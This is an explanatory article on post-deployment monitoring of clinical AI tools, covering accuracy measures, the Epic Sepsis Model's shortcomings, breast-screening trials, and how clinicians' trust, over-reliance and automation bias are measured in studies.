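# Monitoring Clinical AI Tools After Deployment: Trust, Automation Bias and Loss of Clinical Skill

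## What hospitals monitor once an AI tool is in use

A clinical AI tool is software that gives a clinician a finding, alert, risk estimate, suggested diagnosis or treatment, or draft text for a particular patient. Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to observe both the tool and the people who use it after a hospital introduces it. This is necessary even if the tool tested well before purchase, because conditions change. Scanners get new software, the mix of patients shifts, the supplier releases an update, and staff change how they work as they get used to the tool.

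Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used a national survey of 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 81% had adopted AI in some form by 2025. Many of the uses they counted are administrative, such as billing and scheduling. The clinical uses fall roughly into four kinds.

Image-detection tools mark suspected abnormalities on a scan. A typical one checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall) and flags suspicious images for a doctor to review. In the survey, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images.

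Deterioration alert systems monitor patients' records. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic Systems sells to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes, the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). About 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks.

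To get language-model advice, a doctor describes a case to a model such as GPT-4, which returns possible diagnoses or next steps. The survey has no separate figure for this use, only 54% for "clinical decision support", which also includes older predictive software.

Note drafting is the newest of the four and already the most common, used by 73% of hospitals. The software records the consultation and writes a structured clinical note, which the clinician should check before it enters the record. Errors are wrong or missing sentences, and they may do no harm until another clinician relies on the note weeks later.

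### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

People often use these three words interchangeably. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting*, its guidance for British radiology and cancer departments, keeps them apart. Evaluation takes place before or at the point of deployment and confirms that the tool performs as expected. An audit is a structured, periodic review of the tool's outputs against a reference standard, meaning the best available answer for each case. Monitoring in the narrow sense is routine observation of indicators that can reveal change over time. (The College also uses "post-deployment monitoring" for everything a hospital does after go-live, audits included, and that wider sense is the usual one.)

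Audits differ from routine monitoring partly in how much expert time they take, because somebody has to establish the truth about each case. Routine monitoring can use proxies that are easy to measure, such as the share of scans that the tool flags. One of the College's case studies describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI tool's recall rate, until it was flagging nearly half of all examinations. Counting flags is enough to catch that, but it would miss a tool that had begun to flag the wrong patients at its usual rate.

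The College names three areas to monitor: people, process and product. "People" covers how staff interact with the software and whether all users use it as clinically intended. "Process" covers whether every relevant image reaches the tool and whether results come back promptly. "Product" covers the algorithm's accuracy.

A hypothetical case in the guidance shows why hospitals need to monitor process and people as well as the algorithm's accuracy. A hospital uses an AI tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with bleeding inside the skull has a scan, but the tool is approved only for adults, so the scan is not moved up. The radiographer notices the abnormality but doesn't raise it, assuming the tool will. The report comes several hours late. An audit of the algorithm on adult scans would have found nothing wrong. The process fault was that adult and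 child scans went to the same list, and the people fault was that staff did not know the tool's limits. The department then keeps the tool for adults and sends every child's head scan to the top of the list.

### Accuracy, with a small example

Suppose a pneumothorax tool processes 1,000 chest X-rays, and expert reviewers, whose readings are the reference standard, find the condition in 50 of the patients.

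| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the X-ray | 40 | 95 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). A doctor who receives a flag also wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%). This value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones.

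Developers often summarise a risk score's performance with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A tool can have a good AUC but a poor positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a tool for predicting which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC met the usual threshold, but when the oversight committee asked how often a high-risk flag was correct, it learned that most were wrong. According to the post, a team that gets ten alerts a week and sees one or two of those patients readmitted will soon stop reading the alerts, which makes the AUC largely irrelevant.

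In shadow mode, the software runs on real cases but clinicians don't see its output, so a hospital can make some of these measurements before anyone acts on the tool. If the radiologists in the example above reported 44 of the 50 cases and the tool flagged four of the six they missed, what the College calls the enhanced detection rate would be 4 out of 50, or 8%. This is best read as an upper limit on the extra cases the tool could find in live use, because a radiologist still has to look at the flag and believe it.

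A tool's measured accuracy depends on the reference standard. The College prefers pathology or the patient's final outcome, but accepts that it may have to be the radiologist's report. In the example, an auditor who took the original reports as the truth would count the tool's four most useful flags as false alarms. Once the tool is in use, radiologists see its output before writing their reports. If they defer to it, their reports agree with it more often and it appears more accurate than it is.

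### Why an accurate model does not settle safety

The strongest evidence that clinicians and software can do better together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. It randomised nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

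Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Radiologists carried out 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 against 109,692), and false positives did not rise significantly. Finding more cancers at screening has little value if the number that surface between screening rounds does not fall. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would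 never have caused harm).

All these figures describe radiologists and software working under a particular set of rules, so a hospital that buys the same software but arranges the reading differently cannot assume the same result. Results can also change with the software version. In the comparison of versions cited above, a newer release of a mammography model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, while the older release gave it to 87.1%.

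With language models, the gap between what the model can do and what its users achieve has so far been wider. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found one eligible randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. This was a single trial on paper cases with a model that has long since been surpassed, so the scores will not carry over to current tools. But a better model would not necessarily have closed the gap, because GPT-4 already scored far higher than the doctors using it. It is not clear from the scores whether those doctors rejected good advice or failed to get it from the model.

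The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the opposite case, a weak model in wide use. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%) and sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. By those figures, only about one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported values as high as 0.83.

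Hundreds of hospitals could run such a tool without noticing the failure because bedside staff see alerts one at a time, and a false one looks like every other false alarm on the ward. A missed case produces no alert. The team recognises the sepsis by other means, treats it, and has no reason to look up the score. The failure becomes visible only when somebody collects every sepsis case and counts how many the tool flagged. Sánchez similarly distinguishes an outright contradiction, which a clinician can spot at the bedside, from a failure across a whole group of patients, which routine use did not reveal in this case.

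Epic disputed the findings over the reference standard used to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis from billing codes alone, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, while the old version silently scored the same patients in the background. The new version performed better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score at that threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so hospitals have good reason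 not to copy each other's settings. Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original version in August 2025.

### How far practice lags behind the advice

Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), writing for five radiology societies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, already advised departments to test a tool on their own patients before using it and to watch for drift in its accuracy afterwards.

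Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, asked 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States how they monitored AI tools. Ten were not monitoring, mostly because their projects were still being evaluated and were not yet in routine use. The most common method was to review past cases by hand and compare the tool's result with the radiology report. Only one participant described using software to extract diagnoses from reports. The main obstacle was time, and one radiologist had done the work unpaid. Several doubted the value of an on-screen agree-or-disagree button because busy colleagues skip it and those who do use it tend to record errors but not normal cases.

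The interviews date from spring 2024 and the sample is small. The researchers also chose people with a known interest in AI, so ordinary departments were probably doing less.

Surveys of US hospitals look more encouraging on paper. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported on an earlier national study in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. By 2024, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI said they did some evaluation or monitoring after go-live. That could mean anything from a live dashboard to a yearly spreadsheet, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement says most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

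Hospitals have meanwhile moved towards the AI tools that are hardest to check. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, the kind that writes text, in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The Royal College of Radiologists excludes language-model tools from its guidance. According to the IHI post, the standard measures do not transfer well to generated text, and structured review by clinicians is among the early substitutes.

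When hospitals monitor an AI tool after deployment, they mostly monitor the product itself. The people it affects are harder to observe, but a hospital can try to track four things. Clinicians' trust is their attitude towards the tool, which may not match its reliability. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, and to find it a hospital has to audit what clinicians did when the tool was wrong. Unassisted skill is how well clinicians perform without the tool after months or years of working with it. The fourth is the trust of patients, who never see the tool's output but live with the decisions it influences.

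## Clinicians' trust and whether it matches the tool's reliability

Researchers studying trust in clinical AI often start from *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See's paper on automation in general. Lee and See argued that trust guides how much people rely on an automated system when they cannot fully inspect or understand it, and that safe use needs "appropriate reliance" rather than blind acceptance or blanket rejection. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) apply this idea to medicine, where clinicians rely appropriately on AI when they accept correct recommendations and question or reject those that are unsafe, wrong or poorly supported.

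This definition distinguishes trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Trust is an attitude, comprising a clinician's opinion of the tool and willingness to depend on it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, chiefly how often it is right and for which patients. For example, a radiologist with a low opinion of the pneumothorax tool from the previous section may still act on its flags at the end of a long shift. A colleague who thinks highly of it may overrule a flag because the edge it marks is obviously a fold of skin. Only about 30% of the flags are correct, regardless of either radiologist's opinion.

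It is reliance that affects the patient, so a hospital that measures trust is measuring something one step removed from what it cares about.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose a tool gives advice in 200 cases, and reviewers later find that the advice was right in 160 and wrong in 40.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (160) | 144 (appropriate) | 16 (under-reliance) |
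| Advice wrong (40) | 20 (over-reliance) | 20 (appropriate) |

The wrong-advice acceptance rate is the share of wrong advice the clinician followed, here 20 of 40, or 50%. The right-advice rejection rate is the share of right advice the clinician turned down, here 16 of 160, or 10%. Each rate uses its own row total as the denominator. The denominator needs checking whenever somebody quotes a figure for over-reliance, because the same 20 cases are also 10% of all 200 cases and 12% of the 164 pieces of advice the clinician accepted, and both figures make over-reliance look less serious.

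A hospital needs to measure both how often clinicians reject the tool's correct advice and how often they follow its wrong advice. A clinician who accepts everything never rejects correct advice but follows all of the wrong advice, and the reverse is true of one who ignores the tool.

Now suppose the hospital worries about the 16 correct outputs that went unused and runs a campaign to build confidence in the tool. Clinicians then accept 156 of the 160 right outputs and 34 of the 40 wrong ones. Overall acceptance rises from 82% to 95%, and a staff survey would probably show more trust, but mistakes also rise, from 36 to 38. Whether patients are better off depends on how much harm each mistake does. A radiologist who rejects a correct flag may leave a collapsed lung untreated, while one who accepts a false flag may order an unnecessary CT scan or, worse, insert an unnecessary chest drain.

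Raising trust is therefore a worse target than widening the gap between how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Before the campaign, clinicians accepted 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Afterwards they accepted 97.5% and 85%, so they had become worse at telling good advice from bad.

The right level of trust also changes when the tool does. If a software update leaves the tool right in only 120 of 200 cases, and clinicians still accept 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, mistakes rise from 36 to 52 even though the clinicians' attitudes and habits have not changed. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a systematic review, notes more generally that trust is valuable only when the system is reliable.

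The table simplifies clinical work in two ways. First, doctors do not always accept or reject advice as a whole. Choudhury and colleagues cite intensive care research in which clinicians often accepted part of a treatment recommendation, rejected another part or delayed acting. Second, a clinician who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer without relying on it.

### What questionnaires measure

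The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. The respondent rates 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". The researcher reverses the scores on the negative statements and averages all 12.

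Researchers used the scale for more than 20 years with little testing. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, then tested whether its scores differ between good and bad AI systems. They recruited 270 American adults online and gave each a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual shopping assistant or a medical diagnosis app. In some versions the product had worked well and in others badly. Trust in the medical app averaged 4.66 when it had worked well and 2.66 when it had not. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the product's recommendations.

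That is reasonable evidence that the scale measures an attitude, but weaker evidence about its use in a hospital. The participants were members of the public imagining a product, and the researchers had told them how well it performed, whereas clinicians have to work that out one patient at a time. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that stated intentions can differ from behaviour, and they call for tests against what people do.

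Twelve questions are too many to ask busy people repeatedly, so the same team cut the scale to three. Respondents rate how far they feel confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. In a further experiment, the short form separated good from bad performance at least as clearly as the full one, with average scores of 5.22 for good performance and 2.66 for bad. A hospital could survey staff with these questions before go-live, a month later and after each software update. A sudden drop in the score would be a reason to investigate, though the score would not explain the cause. A steady score would not prove that the tool was still performing as before.

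TrAAIT is a 20-item questionnaire for clinicians that takes about five minutes. Its developers built it with 93 clinicians who used an AI-based communication app, then tested it at a cancer centre on 73 clinicians who used speech-to-text software to write notes. It breaks trust down into the credibility of the information, the value of the application and the application's reliability, so a manager can see which of these is holding people back. Trust scores accounted for 56% of the variation in clinicians' willingness to adopt the software. For a hospital that wants to know why staff are avoiding a tool, this is probably the most useful of the three instruments. But the developers judged the questionnaire by how well its scores tracked acceptance, so a doctor who signed off every wrongly transcribed dose could still get a high trust score. Also, neither of the two products gives diagnostic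 advice.

Some questions about trust actually measure reliance, and a few give high scores for over-reliance. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used an eight-item scale that includes the statement "I would rely on AI without hesitation". Nurses who strongly agree get the maximum score, though their answer can fairly be described as over-reliance.

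A single overall trust score can also hide the cases that matter most. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients but only 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* would not fully trust a tool until it had been shown to work on the hospital's own patients. A questionnaire would record this as low trust, even though it seems sensible.

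None of these questionnaires compares a clinician's opinion with the tool's record. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, describes a scale from robotics research on which people estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will meet certain criteria. A hospital could adapt this by asking radiologists how many of the tool's last 100 flags they think were correct, then comparing their answers with an audit. For the pneumothorax tool, the true figure would be about 30. A radiologist who answers 80 overestimates the tool's reliability, and one who answers 5 underestimates it. The question would need piloting, and people can know the right percentage without being able to tell which flags are false.

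### Recording decisions before and after the advice

A more direct method is to record the clinician's answer before and after showing them the tool's output. The tool has helped if they change a wrong answer to a right one, and done harm if they change a right answer to a wrong one. When a clinician finishes with the tool's wrong answer, their first answer shows whether they were already wrong or changed their mind.

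Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this design with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant received three of 21 sets of X-rays of the hand, arm or shoulder region and decided whether they showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the model and decided again. Finally, they saw the model's classification, with its confidence as a percentage, and decided a third time. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 sets, and one of its wrong answers had a confidence of 99.3%.

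When the model was right, participants' accuracy rose by 13 percentage points between their first and last answers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by about 5 points overall and by nearly 10 among the students. Students reported changing their minds after the model's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. Trust fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale in both groups over the course of the study, but the model's mistakes still lowered accuracy. Nobody had told participants which answers were correct, so trust must have fallen because the outputs themselves looked doubtful.

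The size of these effects is uncertain. Rainey and colleagues reported a statistically significant change when the model was right but not when it was wrong. Participants' unaided accuracy was only 52% on a yes-or-no question, and 43% of them viewed the X-rays on a phone. Sixteen of the 94 gave no final trust rating. The researchers also compared the accuracy of whole groups, so one participant's switch from right to wrong could cancel out another's switch from wrong to right. A hospital that uses this method should count the two kinds of switch separately.

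Asking clinicians to write down their own answer before they see the tool's output is also likely to change what is being measured. Having already thought about the case, they may be less inclined to follow a wrong suggestion than if the output had been on the screen from the start. The extra step also takes time, so it suits occasional samples better than every case.

### Evidence that stated trust and behaviour diverge

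Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found 57 that measured trust. Of these, 41 used clinicians' self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only six compared trust or reliance with whether the AI was correct (some used more than one method). They concluded that the literature is too uneven to show how far stated trust and behaviour differ, or in which direction. They recommend measuring stated trust, behaviour and the AI's correctness together.

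Choudhury and colleagues measured trust and behaviour on the same cases. They recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors through a paid online panel, and each worked through 21 short descriptions of patients with common complaints. Each description came with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation, which were right in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it had been right and gained or lost ten points.

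Participants noticed some difference between right and wrong recommendations. Before seeing any feedback on a case, they rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than right ones, after adjustment for other factors. Yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). The 16% rests partly on an assumption, because half the participants had a 45-second limit and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding the missing answers, participants rejected 13% of the right recommendations and accepted 52% of the wrong ones.

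The fifth case is a small example of this pattern. After four correct recommendations, the tool gave a wrong one. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the recommendation.

The data don't establish that these people saw the error and went along with it. The 16 who accepted the recommendation may have rated it highly and the 18 who rejected it may have rated it very low, so that everyone acted on their own opinion and only the average looks inconsistent. Choudhury and colleagues did not test the link between rating and decision within individuals. Their result supports a narrower conclusion that still matters for monitoring, which is that a hospital cannot tell from a fall in average trust how much wrong advice its clinicians are accepting.

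The 50% figure is also not an estimate for a real ward, because the tool was wrong more often than right and participants lost ten points for a wrong decision. Participants also reported their own professional status, and most were nurses judging diagnoses outside a clinical setting.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether doctors judge AI better when they can see how it reached its answer. An agentic model calls on outside tools as it works, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, and in this study it showed the doctor each step. One case involved a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. The model first chose the standard drug, adenosine. It then looked up a guideline, which the doctor could also check, found that asthma ruled out adenosine, and recommended verapamil.

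Three doctors reviewed 315 cases between them, comparing OpenAI's o3 using its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 cases. But its final answer was right in only 110 of the 315, so in at least 155 cases the doctors preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

Yan and colleagues report over-reliance of 23.9% for the agentic model and 27.4% for the version without tools. "Aversion" to correct answers was 4.6% for the agentic model and 52.9% for the other. The case counts show that they correctly calculated over-reliance as a share of wrong answers and aversion as a share of right answers.

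| | Wrong answers ranked first | Right answers not ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 49 of 205 (24%) | 5 of 110 (5%) |
| o3 without tools | 67 of 245 (27%) | 37 of 70 (53%) |

The definition of trust is the bigger problem. The doctors ranked the three models' answers by which they would be most willing to adopt, and Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if it came first. One answer therefore counted as trusted in every case, even if all three were wrong and the doctor would have used none of them. If two answers were right, one of them had to count as aversion. The version without tools was ranked against a more accurate version of itself, which could explain much of the 53%. The experiment is good evidence that the three doctors preferred the agentic model's answers. It can't show how often doctors accept wrong advice, because no doctor had to accept or reject anything.

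### When clinicians reject good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, perhaps because it rarely looks like an AI problem. Investigators can identify a wrong recommendation that a doctor followed, but when a doctor dismisses a correct one, they see only an ordinary missed diagnosis in the record. The harm to the patient can be the same. In the previous section's shadow-mode example, the tool flagged four cases of pneumothorax that radiologists had missed. If radiologists dismiss such flags once the tool is live, the patients will be no better off than without it.

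Specialists may be especially likely to discount AI advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement either way.

The best-known possible example is the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviewed. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran in late 2023 with 50 doctors in general specialties. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour for up to six cases, based on real patients whose details had never been public. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked the whole answer without knowing which group it came from.

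In the trial described in the previous section, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. After statistical adjustment, the two groups of doctors were still 2 points apart, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 8, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or a small loss from using GPT-4.

The doctors may have seen better answers and ignored them, but there are other explanations. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors typed whatever they thought of, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT once at most. The marking scheme may also have favoured the model, since it gave points for listing evidence and a model can fill in every box within seconds. All 22 surviving transcripts from the GPT-4 group show that doctors used the tool. Somebody would have to compare the model's advice in such transcripts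 with what each doctor then wrote to find out whether they rejected good advice.

Later trials have been more favourable, but they differ too much to support a single conclusion. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 doctors worked through five cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. That review warns against taking the contrast with the earlier trial as proof that the model is generally better at management, because the tasks, the scoring and the way doctors used the model could all explain the difference.

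Less experienced doctors may gain the most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease before and after seeing a language model's suggestions. Their scores rose, and the differences between newly qualified doctors and consultant haematologists were no longer statistically significant. However, with only seven doctors at each level, the study may have been too small to detect remaining differences, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

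The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment covering 2,020 assessments by radiologists, step-by-step explanations of the model's diagnosis improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, 7.2% compared with a diagnosis alone, and 9.7% compared with a list of alternatives. Before switching on explanations for every tool, a hospital should look at the cases in which the model was wrong, because a fluent explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, and an average gain in accuracy would not reveal this.

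## Automation bias and what experiments show

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. According to Sánchez, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. The definition is difficult to apply because it depends on how much weight the evidence warrants. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues described in the previous section, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. That over-reliance is automation bias only if they gave the advice more weight than the evidence they had at the time warranted.

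Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the clinician acts on a wrong output. For example, a pneumothorax tool marks a fold of skin as the edge of a collapsed lung, and the doctor orders an unnecessary CT scan. In an omission error, the clinician misses something because the tool did not flag it. For example, the tool leaves a small pneumothorax unmarked, and a doctor who would have found it without the tool reports the X-ray as normal. Omission errors are harder to trace because the log contains no flag that anybody accepted or rejected.

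Complacency and anchoring resemble automation bias. Complacency is reduced checking. A radiologist who skims every unflagged X-ray is complacent even in a week when the tool misses nothing, whereas a radiologist with automation bias may study the image carefully and still defer to the output. Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees, and a referral letter that suggests pneumonia can anchor a doctor just as well as software can. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a simulation with six breast radiologists, recorded automation bias in 36.1% of cases with deliberately discordant AI output and anchoring in 33.9%.

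The third is reasonable deference, or following a usually accurate source unless something in the case is strong enough to outweigh it. It is the hardest to tell from bias because both lead to the same mistake when the source is wrong.

### A tool that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a radiologist knows that a pneumothorax tool has been right on 95% of X-rays. The tool does not flag one image, the radiologist reports no pneumothorax, and the patient turns out to have one.

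A radiologist who always follows a tool that is wrong on 5 X-rays in 100 will accept all of its errors, so their wrong-advice acceptance rate will be 100%. If they would have been wrong on 15 in 100 without the tool, following it is still a sensible policy, and a bad outcome on one X-ray does not show that they were biased.

How much weight a tool's answer deserves depends on the strength of the evidence against it. If the tool has a 95% record, the odds that its output is right are 19 to 1. Suppose it reports no collapsed lung, but the radiologist notices a faint line that is five times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right. The odds drop to 19 to 5, which still gives a 79% probability that the tool is right. If the line is so clear that it is 50 times as common when the tool is wrong, the odds become 19 to 50 and the probability falls to 28%. A radiologist who sticks with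 the tool's answer in the second case is giving it too much weight. In the first case the answer is defensible, but a 21% chance of a collapsed lung is ample reason to look again, and a radiologist who doesn't is complacent.

Nobody does this calculation in practice, but it shows which facts an investigator needs. These include what was visible on the X-ray and whether the same radiologist or similar colleagues usually find such a pneumothorax without the tool. If most do, the tool's output probably contributed to the miss, but if hardly anyone does, this was a hard case and bad luck. Reading times and viewing logs can help show whether the radiologist checked the image as usual.

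The 95% figure can also mislead. In the first section's example, 50 of 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, so a tool that never flagged anybody would be right 95% of the time. The relevant figure is how often an unflagged X-ray is really clear in patients like this one. If staff knew that the tool did badly on patients lying flat, and this patient was lying flat, they had much less reason to defer to it.

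A single case is often too ambiguous to show whether a radiologist has automation bias. A series of cases is more informative, because a radiologist who weighs the evidence will reject an AI tool's output more often when the signs against it are stronger. A radiologist who accepts the output equally often, however strong those signs are, is biased.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

To test for automation bias, experimenters can decide in advance which AI outputs will be wrong. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image was shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. This category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and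 wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
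| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced group was also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

Some of this may have been reasonable deference. The inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. They had been reading mammograms for five months and had just seen the system make ten correct suggestions, so they had reason to think it was more accurate than they were. That explanation is less convincing for the radiologists with more than ten years' experience, although there were only five of them.

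A small study of autism assessment also found that less experienced clinicians were more vulnerable. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, reported that trainees were right in 69% of decisions when the software's suggestion was right and in none when it was wrong. For clinicians who had finished their training, the figures were 56% and 67%. The trainees' 0% appears, from the reported percentages, to be based on only four decisions, so it is weak evidence.

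The main weakness of the mammography experiment is that nobody read the images without a suggestion. The table therefore compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, and some of the gap comes from the benefit of correct suggestions. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

### Dermatologists who mostly kept their own answer

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), the dermatology study that Choudhury and colleagues cited, shows how much those missing first answers can matter. In the study, 223 dermatologists viewed 24 sets of images of skin lesions. For each set, they moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. The researchers told them the AI was about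 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 sets.

The published counts give these results.

| | AI right (4,237 decisions) | AI wrong (1,115 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist correct before the advice | 67% | 51% |
| Dermatologist correct after the advice | 70% | 44% |

The second row shows a gap of 26 percentage points between right and wrong advice, but 16 of those points were there before the dermatologists saw the advice, because they already did worse on the lesions that the AI got wrong. The second row alone therefore overstates the AI's effect. Case difficulty may also explain part of the gap in the mammography experiment, though the 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists is probably too large for it to explain entirely.

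The dermatologists relied on the AI very little. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). Their overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. If they had adopted the AI's answer every time, their accuracy would have been 79%.

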